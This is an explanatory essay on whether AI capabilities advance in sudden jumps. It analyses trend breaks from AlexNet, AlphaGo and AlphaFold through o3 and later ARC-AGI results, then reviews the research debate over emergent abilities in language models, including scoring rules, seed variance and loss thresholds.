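In the ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, programs labeled photographs. A program could make five guesses for each picture, and its error rate was the share of pictures for which every guess was wrong. The best error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012, a program from the University of Toronto, now known as AlexNet, lowered it to 16.4%. Every other team's error rate that year was at least 25%.

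AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures this jump using the error rate, its logarithm and its inverse. The researchers thought the raw error rate was unlikely to follow a straight line, because a drop from 50% to 49% is easier than a drop from 2% to 1%. They found a straight line more plausible for the other two measures.

| Measure | Progress, 2010–2011 | Progress, 2011–2012 | Jump beyond the trend |
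|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3 years |
| Number of times the error rate halved | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4 years |
| Pictures per mistake | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6 years |

All of these figures depend on the difference between the best scores in two contests. If the best team of 2011 had scored 27% instead of 25.8%, the same calculation on the raw error rate would give 8 years instead of 3. AlexNet was clearly far ahead of its competitors, but two earlier scores are too few to estimate by how many years.

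AlexNet was a convolutional neural network, a type of model that researchers had been using to read handwriting since the 1990s. Such a network detects small patterns in an image and combines them into larger ones. Alex Krizhevsky and his colleagues built a much larger one, changed some details of the training, and trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs. The training took less than a week on two graphics processors (GPUs), chips made for video games that can do many calculations at once.

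Without GPUs, training a network of that size would have taken far too long, so compute was essential to the result. But two gaming cards cost little, and other teams could have bought them too. AlexNet beat those teams because its method could turn this compute into accuracy. Its often-quoted error rate of 15.3% comes from a version that also learned from pictures outside the contest's training set, which lowered the error slightly. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* uses that figure. The better of two human annotators had an error rate of 5.1%, so AlexNet was a long way from human accuracy with or without the extra data.

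According to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the compute used in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold, or about 18 doublings, in the five years between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program of 2017. The trend in benchmark scores from those years therefore partly reflects rising spending on compute, and a laboratory that spends more than its predecessors can break that trend without a better method.

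### AlphaGo (2015–2016)

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every continuation. The best programs before AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many partly random games from the current position and favours the moves that win most often.

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how Google DeepMind added two neural networks to this search. The policy network learned from almost 30 million positions in human games to predict which moves a strong player would consider, so the program searches fewer moves from each position. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, which reduces how many moves ahead the program has to search. The team trained the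 value network on one position from each of more than 30 million games the program played against itself, because an earlier version trained on whole games had memorised the results.

On the Elo scale used to rate Go programs, a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games and corresponds to roughly one amateur rank. Crazy Stone, the best earlier program in DeepMind's tournament, was rated 1929. AlphaGo, running on a single machine, was rated 2890, about four ranks higher, and won 494 of its 495 games against other programs. In October 2015, a version running on many machines beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

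Silver and colleagues wrote that people had believed a victory over a professional was at least a decade away. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage doubted that the result was so sudden. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), written just before the Lee match, he pointed out that nobody had surveyed experts rigorously and that some had been more optimistic. Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a form of poker, had predicted that it would take five years at most. In 2011, the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in Go programs' ratings and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was only about one year off.

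Progress slowed after Yamashita made his forecast, so an extrapolation from 2014 would have given a later date than his. Progress then sped up again before DeepMind announced its result. Facebook's program had gained two or three ranks in a few months by using neural networks, and an experimental version of another program, Zen, had briefly reached a still higher rank. AlphaGo's lead of four ranks equals about four years of progress at one rank a year, or eight years at half a rank a year. Both rates are only illustrations, but the number of years depends heavily on whether the slow years count as the trend.

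Brundage's main argument was that comparing the largest AlphaGo with earlier programs mixed the effect of a better method with the effect of a much bigger computer. With one GPU, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone, and with 280 GPUs it was far stronger than Fan Hui. Silver and colleagues published ratings that make it possible to examine this more closely.

| Program | GPUs in use | Elo rating |
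|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 0 | 1929 |
| AlphaGo's search without either network | 0 | 1457 |
| AlphaGo | 1 | 2181 |
| AlphaGo | 2 | 2738 |
| AlphaGo | 8 | 2890 |
| AlphaGo | 280 | 3168 |

Going from one GPU to two added 557 rating points, more than the next 278 GPUs added. A single GPU seems to have been too slow to supply the networks' estimates as fast as the search needed them, which makes it a misleading baseline. With two, AlphaGo was about 800 points ahead of Crazy Stone while taking two seconds a move instead of five. The ratings for different numbers of GPUs come from games between versions of AlphaGo, which can exaggerate differences in strength. Even so, AlphaGo did not need a large computer during play to gain most of its lead over earlier programs.

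DeepMind used 50 GPUs for three weeks to train AlphaGo's policy network on human games, for another day to improve it through self-play, and for a week to train the value network. A team of 15 to 20 people worked on the project, while one or two worked on Facebook's program. Brundage was therefore right that DeepMind had devoted far more resources to the problem than anyone before. Those resources produced a stronger program because of the networks, since AlphaGo's search was weaker than Crazy Stone without them.

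In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo played move 37, which professional commentators at first thought was a mistake. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page puts the chance of that move being played at 1 in 10,000, or 13.3 bits of surprise. Lee said he had thought AlphaGo was just a calculating machine until he saw the move. Many people have taken it as evidence of a new kind of ability, because a program that only imitated human players would almost never choose it.

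AlphaGo's search explains the move, so it was surprising but not confounding in Morgan's sense. The policy network rated the move as unlikely for a human, and the rest of the program found that it led to good positions. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which helped him to his only win, had the same 1 in 10,000 chance, so human players could find improbable moves too. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, still sees move 37 as a sign of creativity, but of a limited kind. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) argues that true invention would mean creating a game as deep as Go, not just finding a new strategy within its rules.

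### AlphaFold (2018–2020)

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Predicting the shape from the chain had been an open problem for 50 years. CASP, a contest held every two years, tests such predictions on proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, so no team can look up the answers. The main score, from 0 to 100, is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a prediction puts close to their true positions.

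On the hardest targets, proteins that resemble no known structure, the best team's median score was about 40 or lower in every contest from 2006 to 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020. AlphaFold 2's median score across all targets was 92.4, and the organisers consider a score of about 90 comparable to laboratory measurement.

The result of the trend-break test for AlphaFold 2 depends heavily on the year the trend starts. Measured from 2016, the best score had been rising by nine or ten points a year, and AlphaFold 2 was about a year ahead of the trend. Measured from 2006, the best score had been rising by less than two points a year, and AlphaFold 2 was well over a decade ahead. The difference is due to the first AlphaFold, which broke an almost flat trend and so made the next, larger advance look more like a continuation. In such cases,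 AI Impacts adopts a new, faster trend only after two jumps in a row. Under that rule, both versions of AlphaFold count as breaks.

DeepMind also changed the method between the two contests. The first AlphaFold used a neural network to predict distances between pairs of amino acids, and a separate procedure then searched for a shape that fitted them. AlphaFold 2 used a single network that produces the coordinates of the atoms directly, so training could adjust every step to make the final shape more accurate. The team trained it for a few weeks on 128 cores of Google's own AI chips, which was modest for a leading AI model in 2020, though more than most biology groups could use. The known protein structures it learned from were public. Of the jumps discussed here, this one has the strongest case for being mainly a gain in method, because scores had been flat for a decade while computers became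 much faster.

### o3 on ARC-AGI-1 (December 2024)

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet published a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so a program can't succeed by remembering earlier answers. Most people find the puzzles easy.

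In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested a preview version on 100 unpublished puzzles. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported scores of 75.7% and, with 172 times as much compute, 87.5%. It called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". It compared this with OpenAI's earlier GPT models, whose scores had risen from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024.

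o3 was about 56 years ahead of that trend. But specialised programs had done much better than GPT models. On the same kind of unpublished puzzles, the winner of a 2020 contest solved 17% and a leading entry from 2024 solved 56%, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the next version of the benchmark. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that contestants raised the record on a separate set of hidden puzzles from 33% to 55.5% during 2024.

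| Earlier scores that define the trend | Rate of progress | Jump by o3 at 75.7% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT models, 2020 to 2024 | 1.25 points a year | about 56 years |
| Best contest programs, 2020 to 2024 | about 10 points a year | about 2 years |
| Contest record during the five months of the 2024 contest | 4.5 points a month | about 3 months |

The first row shows how far ahead o3 was of general-purpose language models, and the other two show how far ahead it was of any other program. If the question is whether computers could solve such puzzles at all, o3 was early by months or a couple of years. But its result was a new capability to anyone who had believed that language models could never solve them, and ARC Prize had held something close to that belief. Chollet thought that language models fetch and apply memorised patterns, and that o3, unlike its predecessors, could combine those patterns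 into a new procedure for a new puzzle.

This is a guess about how o3 works, since OpenAI had not published the details. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the public practice puzzles. ARC Prize had no version without this training for comparison, so nobody outside OpenAI could say how much this training raised the score.

Using 172 times as much compute, or about seven and a half doublings, added only 11.8 points, which is 1.6 points per doubling. But even the lower-compute setting used a lot of compute, producing six answers per puzzle with about 335,000 tokens (pieces of words). ARC Prize argued that no amount of compute would have brought GPT-4 to the same score. If that is right, the contributions of the new method and the compute can't be separated, because the method let the model use so much inference compute.

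The costs are uncertain too. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2024) noted in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* that running the cheaper setting on 400 public puzzles cost $6,677. ARC Prize now lists $66,772 for the same run, because it switched to the price of a later OpenAI product. For the unpublished puzzles, it now lists $26 per puzzle for the cheaper setting and $4,560 for the expensive one, whereas a person would do one for about $5.

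The o3 released to customers in April 2025 was a different model from the one announced earlier, with less compute and no direct training on the puzzles. It scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). Scores would therefore rise less on a graph of released models than on a graph of announced ones.

Neither setting reached 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format. About seven months later, in December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 54.2% of ARC-AGI-2 at $15.72 per puzzle, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The trend-break test is of little use for this rise because the models of early 2025 all scored below 5%, a range the benchmark's creators regard as noise. Those models may have been improving at a steady rate, with the benchmark too hard to show it.

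### A jump on one measure, a steady trend on another

The third version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, replaced puzzles with small interactive games. Players get no instructions and have to work out each game's rules and goal by trial and error. Shortly before the release, ARC Prize had concluded in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that AI systems' reasoning was still limited by how much they knew about a subject. The first results seemed to support this. People could solve every game, while the best AI model in March 2026 scored 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

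AI Impacts would not have applied its test to the July result, which had only one earlier score to compare with, but the September result has two. The best score rose by about 7.4 points a month from March to July, and at that rate Astra was about three months ahead. Part of the steepness comes from the scoring rule. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a level's score is the square of the player's efficiency, so a program that needs ten times as many actions as a good human player scores 1% on that level, not 10%.

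Over nearly the same period, a broader measure shows no sign of a break in the trend. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 has 150. OpenAI's best score on the index rose from 162 to 167, the score of GPT-6 Astra, in 133 days. That is a rate of 13.7 points a year, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 14 for the trend since September 2024. At the trend rate, the gain would have been 5.1 points, so OpenAI reached 167 about three days later than expected. Because the scores are whole numbers, that estimate could easily be off by three weeks in either direction.

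A steady gain in general ability can carry a model quickly across the range of difficulty that a single benchmark covers. OpenAI may also have put special effort into interactive games, or Astra may have gained an ability that matters on ARC-AGI-3 and hardly at all elsewhere. The two trends alone can't distinguish these explanations. But they are evidence against a sudden leap in Astra's general ability, which would have shown up in the index.

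### Did progress speed up in 2024?

A trend can also break by changing slope, without any single result standing out. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for such a change in four measures. The first three were Epoch AI's own index, an index it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. The fourth was the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes on half of its attempts, measured by the time a skilled person would need.

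The mathematics index shows how results from different tests can share a scale. The probability that a model of ability θ answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* says how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. The researchers chose the values that best fitted all the answers together. A model that has taken only the harder tests can then have a fair rating alongside one that has taken only the easier tests.

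For each measure, the researchers fitted eight curves to the early data and checked how well each predicted the next six months of scores. They then added one more result to the early data and repeated the test. This is a better check than judging how well each curve fits all the data, because a curve with many bends can fit old data well and still predict badly.

On three of the four measures, a straight line predicted worse than curves that allowed progress to speed up. Two separate lines predicted best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which write out their working as o3 does. The reasoning models started higher, and their line was two to three times as steep. WeirdML, the fourth measure, showed no acceleration.

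The result is good evidence that progress on these three measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because companies began to use more inference compute and more reinforcement learning within the same few months, and Epoch AI could not separate these changes from reasoning itself. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, so the exact rate is uncertain. The split into two groups of models also depends partly on hindsight, since nobody would have grouped them this way before reasoning models existed.

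It is unclear how far the acceleration extends beyond these measures. All three mainly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, and companies have concentrated their training on such tasks. WeirdML shows no acceleration, possibly because it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. But its data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which is too little to detect a modest change in slope.

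The starting date of a trend matters even more once progress has accelerated. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, reports a time horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out 109 days later. Opus 4.5 was almost exactly on time by the trend since 2019, in which the time horizon doubled about every 196 days, but almost two months late by the trend since 2024, in which it doubled every 89 days.

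### When the test conditions change

All of these calculations assume that the old and new scores come from the same test under the same conditions. One condition that often changes is the harness, the software around a model during a test. ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory of a long session.

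The 37-point difference is larger than the difference between Claude Opus 5 and Astra on the standard harness. A graph with 99.9% next to Opus 5's 30.2% would show a rise of almost 70 points in six weeks, more than half of it from the harness. The higher score is still a real result, because a customer who uses the same software gets the same benefit. To find out how much the new model contributed to it, ARC Prize would have to test older models with equally good software.

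Errors in a benchmark can hide progress or distort its timing. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When it came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the set too easy to remain useful. The two scores come from different versions, because in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the new Tier 4 has 43 problems. If an answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem gets no credit, and correcting the key raises its score even though the model hasn't changed. The increase from 5% to 97.6% is much too large for corrections to explain, but they could account for part of any smaller step around June 2026.

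Some of the tests in SWE-bench Verified are faulty, so scores on the benchmark would tend to level off near 84% even if models kept improving at the old rate. The trend-break test would then show a slowdown. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark as flawed.

METR's time horizons have a similar problem at the upper end. METR has few tasks that would take a person longer than 16 hours, and considers measurements above that length unreliable. In May 2026 it could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. In June it published three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and considered none of them robust. Until there are longer tasks, METR's data can't show whether either model was ahead of, on or behind the trend.

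## Can steady improvement look like a sudden new ability?

Researchers plot benchmark scores against a model's size as well as its date, measuring size by training compute or by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. On most tasks, larger language models do steadily better than smaller ones. But on some tasks, all the small models do no better than guessing, and then a larger one suddenly succeeds. Researchers call abilities that appear this way emergent abilities. If they are real, they are strong evidence that AI systems can gain capabilities nobody could have foreseen by studying smaller ones.

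### Abilities that appear with size

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of such cases. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extending the trend from smaller models would not have predicted it. On a graph, the score stays near chance up to some model size and then climbs well above chance.

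Many of the tests used few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples before the question without training the model further. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer scored no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Some techniques also worked only for large models. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, began to help at about 100 billion parameters.

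Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how extrapolation can fail. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance after seeing one solved example. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training was at fault, and suggested trying a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the old design and beat chance at 540 billion parameters, with about eight times GPT-3's training compute, so the problem had been a lack of scale.

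An ability does not always appear at the same model size. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 and a LaMDA model with 137 billion scored close to chance. Better training data may be the reason. Similarly, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) note in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that Meta's LLaMA-13B outscored the largest GPT-3 on MMLU despite using less training compute. They attribute this to more training text and better filtering.

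The definition combines a jump in performance with a failure of prediction, and many readers add that the larger model must work in a new way. These three claims are separate. A score can jump at exactly the model size a forecaster predicted, or rise gradually and still surprise everyone. Neither case shows whether the larger model uses a new mechanism.

### Ten steps in a row

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how the tasks are scored. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. If the model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole task right with probability *p*^10.

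| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

The rise from 50% to 80% per step is the largest in the table, but it adds only 11 points to the final score. The rise from 80% to 95% adds 49. Anyone who sees only the final score would conclude that the model suddenly learned a task it could not do before.

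Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to the way language models improve with size. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and its loss on the correct token is −log *p*, the formula for surprise but usually with natural logarithms. Across many models, the average loss falls smoothly as the number of parameters *N* grows, roughly as (*c*/*N*)^*k*, where *c* and *k* are positive constants. If an answer has *L* tokens and all of them must be right, then

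chance of getting one token right = exp(−(*c*/*N*)^*k*)

accuracy ≈ [exp(−(*c*/*N*)^*k*)]^*L*

Both expressions change smoothly with *N*, but the second stays close to zero for longer and then rises faster, especially if *L* is large. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. If mistakes tended to occur in the same answers, more answers would be completely right and the curve would be less sharp.

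Published scores for three-digit addition fit this account. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the debate, reports scores of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. If each answer has three digits and the model is equally likely to get each of them right, these scores imply an accuracy per digit of 22%, 43% and 93%. For every tenfold increase in parameters, the score for whole sums rises by about 21 points between the first two models and by about 64 between the last two. The accuracy per digit rises by about 64 points and then by about 44, so by this measure progress slowed. The calculation infers the accuracy per digit instead of measuring it, so it shows only that the scores are compatible with steady improvement.

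Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When the researchers counted only exact answers, accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size. They then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct them. On this measure the models improved steadily with size.

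They also gave the models more questions, because a short test can miss a weak ability. A model that solves the ten-step task 0.1% of the time has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test. With enough questions, even the smallest GPT model did better than chance at arithmetic.

Tasks with a single step can show the same effect. In a multiple-choice test, a model usually gets full credit if it gives the right option the highest probability. Suppose it gives the right option 30% and the most likely wrong option 34%, and a slightly larger model reverses these figures. The score on that question goes from zero to full credit, though each probability changed by only four percentage points. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice scores had jumped, Schaeffer and colleagues found no jump under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth.

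More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under one of two scoring rules, exact match or multiple choice. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they counted only the photographs whose error was below a cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability to reconstruct photographs suddenly.

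These experiments prove that a scoring rule can create a jump, and show that one did so for GPT-3's arithmetic. They do not show this for every published case, and Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. One of their tests also has a high threshold for emergence. It divides the total rise in a score by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes, and Berti and colleagues object that the result must be above 100 for a case to count as emergent. Four successively larger models with scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump.

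### Why the exact answer matters

Jason Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that for many tasks people want the exact answer. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Sanmi Koyejo, the senior member of the Stanford team, takes the opposite view in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*. He and his colleagues wanted to know how well a model predicts the first digit, then the second and the third.

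Token edit distance is a strange way to measure closeness in arithmetic. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. The three correct digits can still help a researcher judge whether the model is improving, but a shopkeeper who wants it to do the accounts needs the exact total.

Wei's stronger objection is that a smooth curve drawn after the event does not help anyone predict when success will come. In 2022, he and his colleagues had found that loss on several emergent tasks was improving while accuracy was still near chance, but they could not use this to predict where accuracy would rise. Wei wrote that OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, while other behaviour was unpredictable even from models with half the compute.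 The computer scientist Tianshi Li similarly told Quanta Magazine that the Stanford paper does not explain how to predict which measures will improve abruptly, or when, so in that sense the abilities remain unpredictable.

Prediction is easy in the ten-step example because the steps are known. In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares a model to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump rises gradually, while her chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. A coach who measures the height can predict when she will succeed. But for many real tasks, Barak explains, nobody knows how to break the problem into parts until somebody has solved it, so there is no equivalent of the height to measure.

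In the ten-step example, a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time needs about 1,000 attempts on average to get a correct answer, and a model that succeeds 90% of the time needs 1.1. If a user can easily recognise a correct answer, the weaker model can already do the task given a few thousand attempts, and the stronger one is roughly 900 times more efficient. But if checking an answer takes as much work as producing it, the weaker model is useless and the jump gives the user a new ability.

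### Jumps that remain under other measures

Some jumps remain when the scoring rule changes, though some examples are more convincing than others. Berti and colleagues cite translation from French to English, where scores rose suddenly under BLEU, which compares short runs of words with those in a human translation. They treat BLEU as a continuous measure that gives partial credit. But Schaeffer and colleagues show in an appendix that BLEU can turn a small change in the error rate into a large change in the score, so this example is weak evidence against their argument.

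Transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet, which records how words sound, is a better example of a sudden change. Wei points out that the loss itself bends sharply on this task, which no cutoff or all-or-nothing scoring rule could have caused.

Berti and colleagues also describe an experiment by Gu and others (2025), who trained models on a large collection of web pages mixed with invented biographies. When the biographies made up less than a certain share of the mixture, the models memorised almost nothing from them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Just above that share, they began to memorise. There was a similar threshold in model size, and both thresholds appeared in the loss as well as in accuracy. Gu's explanation is that a model has limited capacity, and training uses it for whatever reduces overall loss most, so rare facts aren't memorised until the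 model is large enough or the facts are common enough. A researcher who knew how training divides this capacity could predict the transition, even though it is sudden.

### Training the same model many times

Most graphs of score against size show one trained model at each size, because training is expensive. But a model's score depends partly on chance, because its parameters start at random values and the training examples come in random order. A number called the seed determines both, so researchers can repeat the same training with different seeds to see how much the score varies.

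In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that largely could not. As model size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, and so did their average accuracy. But the most common score jumped, because beyond a certain size most models succeeded.

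An invented example shows how this can mislead. Training succeeds 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% of the time at four increasing model sizes, and many laboratories each train one model per size. About 74% of them would see failures up to some size and only successes after it, which looks like an emergent ability. But they would disagree about where the jump occurs, with about 40% of all the laboratories finding it at the third size, 17% at the second and 17% at the fourth. Most of the others would see a larger model fail after a smaller one had succeeded.

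Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact scoring had created the two groups of models. They replaced it with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the correct answer. The models still split into two groups, so the scoring rule was not the whole cause.

Highly successful runs appeared abruptly as models grew, first occurring at three layers (successive stages of processing). Single-layer models could add numbers of familiar lengths perfectly, but even the widest never learned to add longer ones. This ability therefore requires a minimum model size, but that minimum is well below the size at which most runs succeed. Someone who trained only one model at each size would probably overestimate it.

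Because training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, Zhao and colleagues took two finished Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and reset the final part of each to random values. They then trained the models further on mixtures of news articles and MMLU questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs of the smaller model scored near zero on MMLU. At 10%, some runs stayed near zero and others scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or better. All runs of the larger model reached that level at 10%.

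Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so a model that scores near zero is not choosing one of the four options. The split therefore mostly reflected whether a run had learned the format of the test, and much less what it had learned about history or law. The split also appeared in the loss on MMLU questions. In a statistical test, the probability of a single group producing such a pattern was below 0.1%. Loss on the general training text showed only one group. The experiment shows that chance can decide whether a small language model learns a specific skill. Nobody has trained a frontier model enough times to find out whether the same happens there.

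### Predicting an ability from loss or fine-tuning

A model's size is only a rough guide to how much it has learned, because a small model trained on more text can match a larger one. Du and colleagues therefore compared models' benchmark scores with their loss on the training text. They trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on text from the same English and Chinese collection and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size.

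On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam and two sets of mathematical word problems), models scored no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. At that loss, the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives the correct next token is about 11%. Below 2.2, scores rose gradually rather than suddenly.

Du and colleagues repeated the two exam tests with continuous measures and found the same threshold. The probability that models assigned to the right answer also began to rise at about 2.2. The Brier score started to improve earlier, but Du and colleagues caution that a better score does not always mean a model has become better at the task.

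Forecasters can therefore predict a planned model's loss from its size and the amount of training text, then read the expected score off the curve that links loss to score. Small models are enough to draw that curve for the eight benchmarks with a steady rise, but not for the other four. Du and colleagues trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and all of them stayed close to chance on those four benchmarks. Nothing in their scores indicated that improvement would begin at a loss of 2.2. Once a larger model has passed that threshold, forecasters can apply the threshold to other models, but only if those models use similar text and divide it into tokens in the same way.

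Even then, loss can be a misleading guide to ability. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and others (2025) in which two models had the same average loss but very different abilities after the researchers changed the type of text.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on examples of one task, offers another way to anticipate new abilities. Zhao and colleagues report that Snell, Wallace, Klein and Levine found in 2024 that fine-tuning can make an ability appear in smaller models than it otherwise would. These models may be large enough to have the ability but have seen too few examples of it in their original training text. A laboratory could therefore fine-tune its small models on a task and treat success as a warning that a larger model may manage the task without fine-tuning. This would not help with a task that nobody has thought to test.

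### Thousands of models on twelve benchmarks

Most reports of emergent abilities come from a few famous model families. Sun and Wang (2025), as summarised by Berti and colleagues, instead used scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. They examined 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of them.

This is good evidence that sudden jumps with size are not typical of language models as a whole, but weaker evidence about any single family. The models on the leaderboard differ in training text and design, so they could gain an ability at different sizes, and an average over thousands of them would then rise smoothly even if each family jumped. Zhao's experiments show this pattern, with a smooth average over runs that mostly either fail or succeed. Sun and Wang's method also fits smooth curves to the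 scores, so it would show a sudden step as a steep slope.

The smooth curves were also hard to extrapolate. Some were U-shaped or wavy. Above about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and 84 billion on the harder ones, further gains became unpredictable, and scores fell on three of the harder benchmarks. A forecast of a model's score could therefore be badly wrong even without a sudden jump in performance.

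### What changes inside the model

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) that AI researchers use "emergence" too loosely, for surprising jumps in accuracy or for anything a model can do without specific training. In physics and biology, the word means that a system has organised itself so that a simpler description explains its behaviour. Physicists can predict a gas's pressure from its temperature and volume, for example, without tracking every molecule. By this standard, an ability is emergent only if a mechanism inside the model explains it without reference to each of the model's billions of parameters.

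Berti and colleagues turn this into tests. They say researchers should find a simple mechanism that accompanies the ability, change the mechanism to see whether the ability changes too, and check that the mechanism explains the behaviour without the remaining detail. Researchers have begun running these tests on a handful of abilities, but most of the 137 on Wei's list remain untested.

Even when a continuous measure jumps, the underlying mechanism may have changed gradually. Barak and his colleagues trained networks to tell whether the number of ones in certain positions of a string of zeros and ones was odd or even. The networks had to discover which positions mattered. Their errors and loss both fell abruptly, but the parameters connected to the right positions had been growing gradually for some time. Measuring loss instead of errors would not have revealed this progress, which the researchers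 found only by looking at the parameters.

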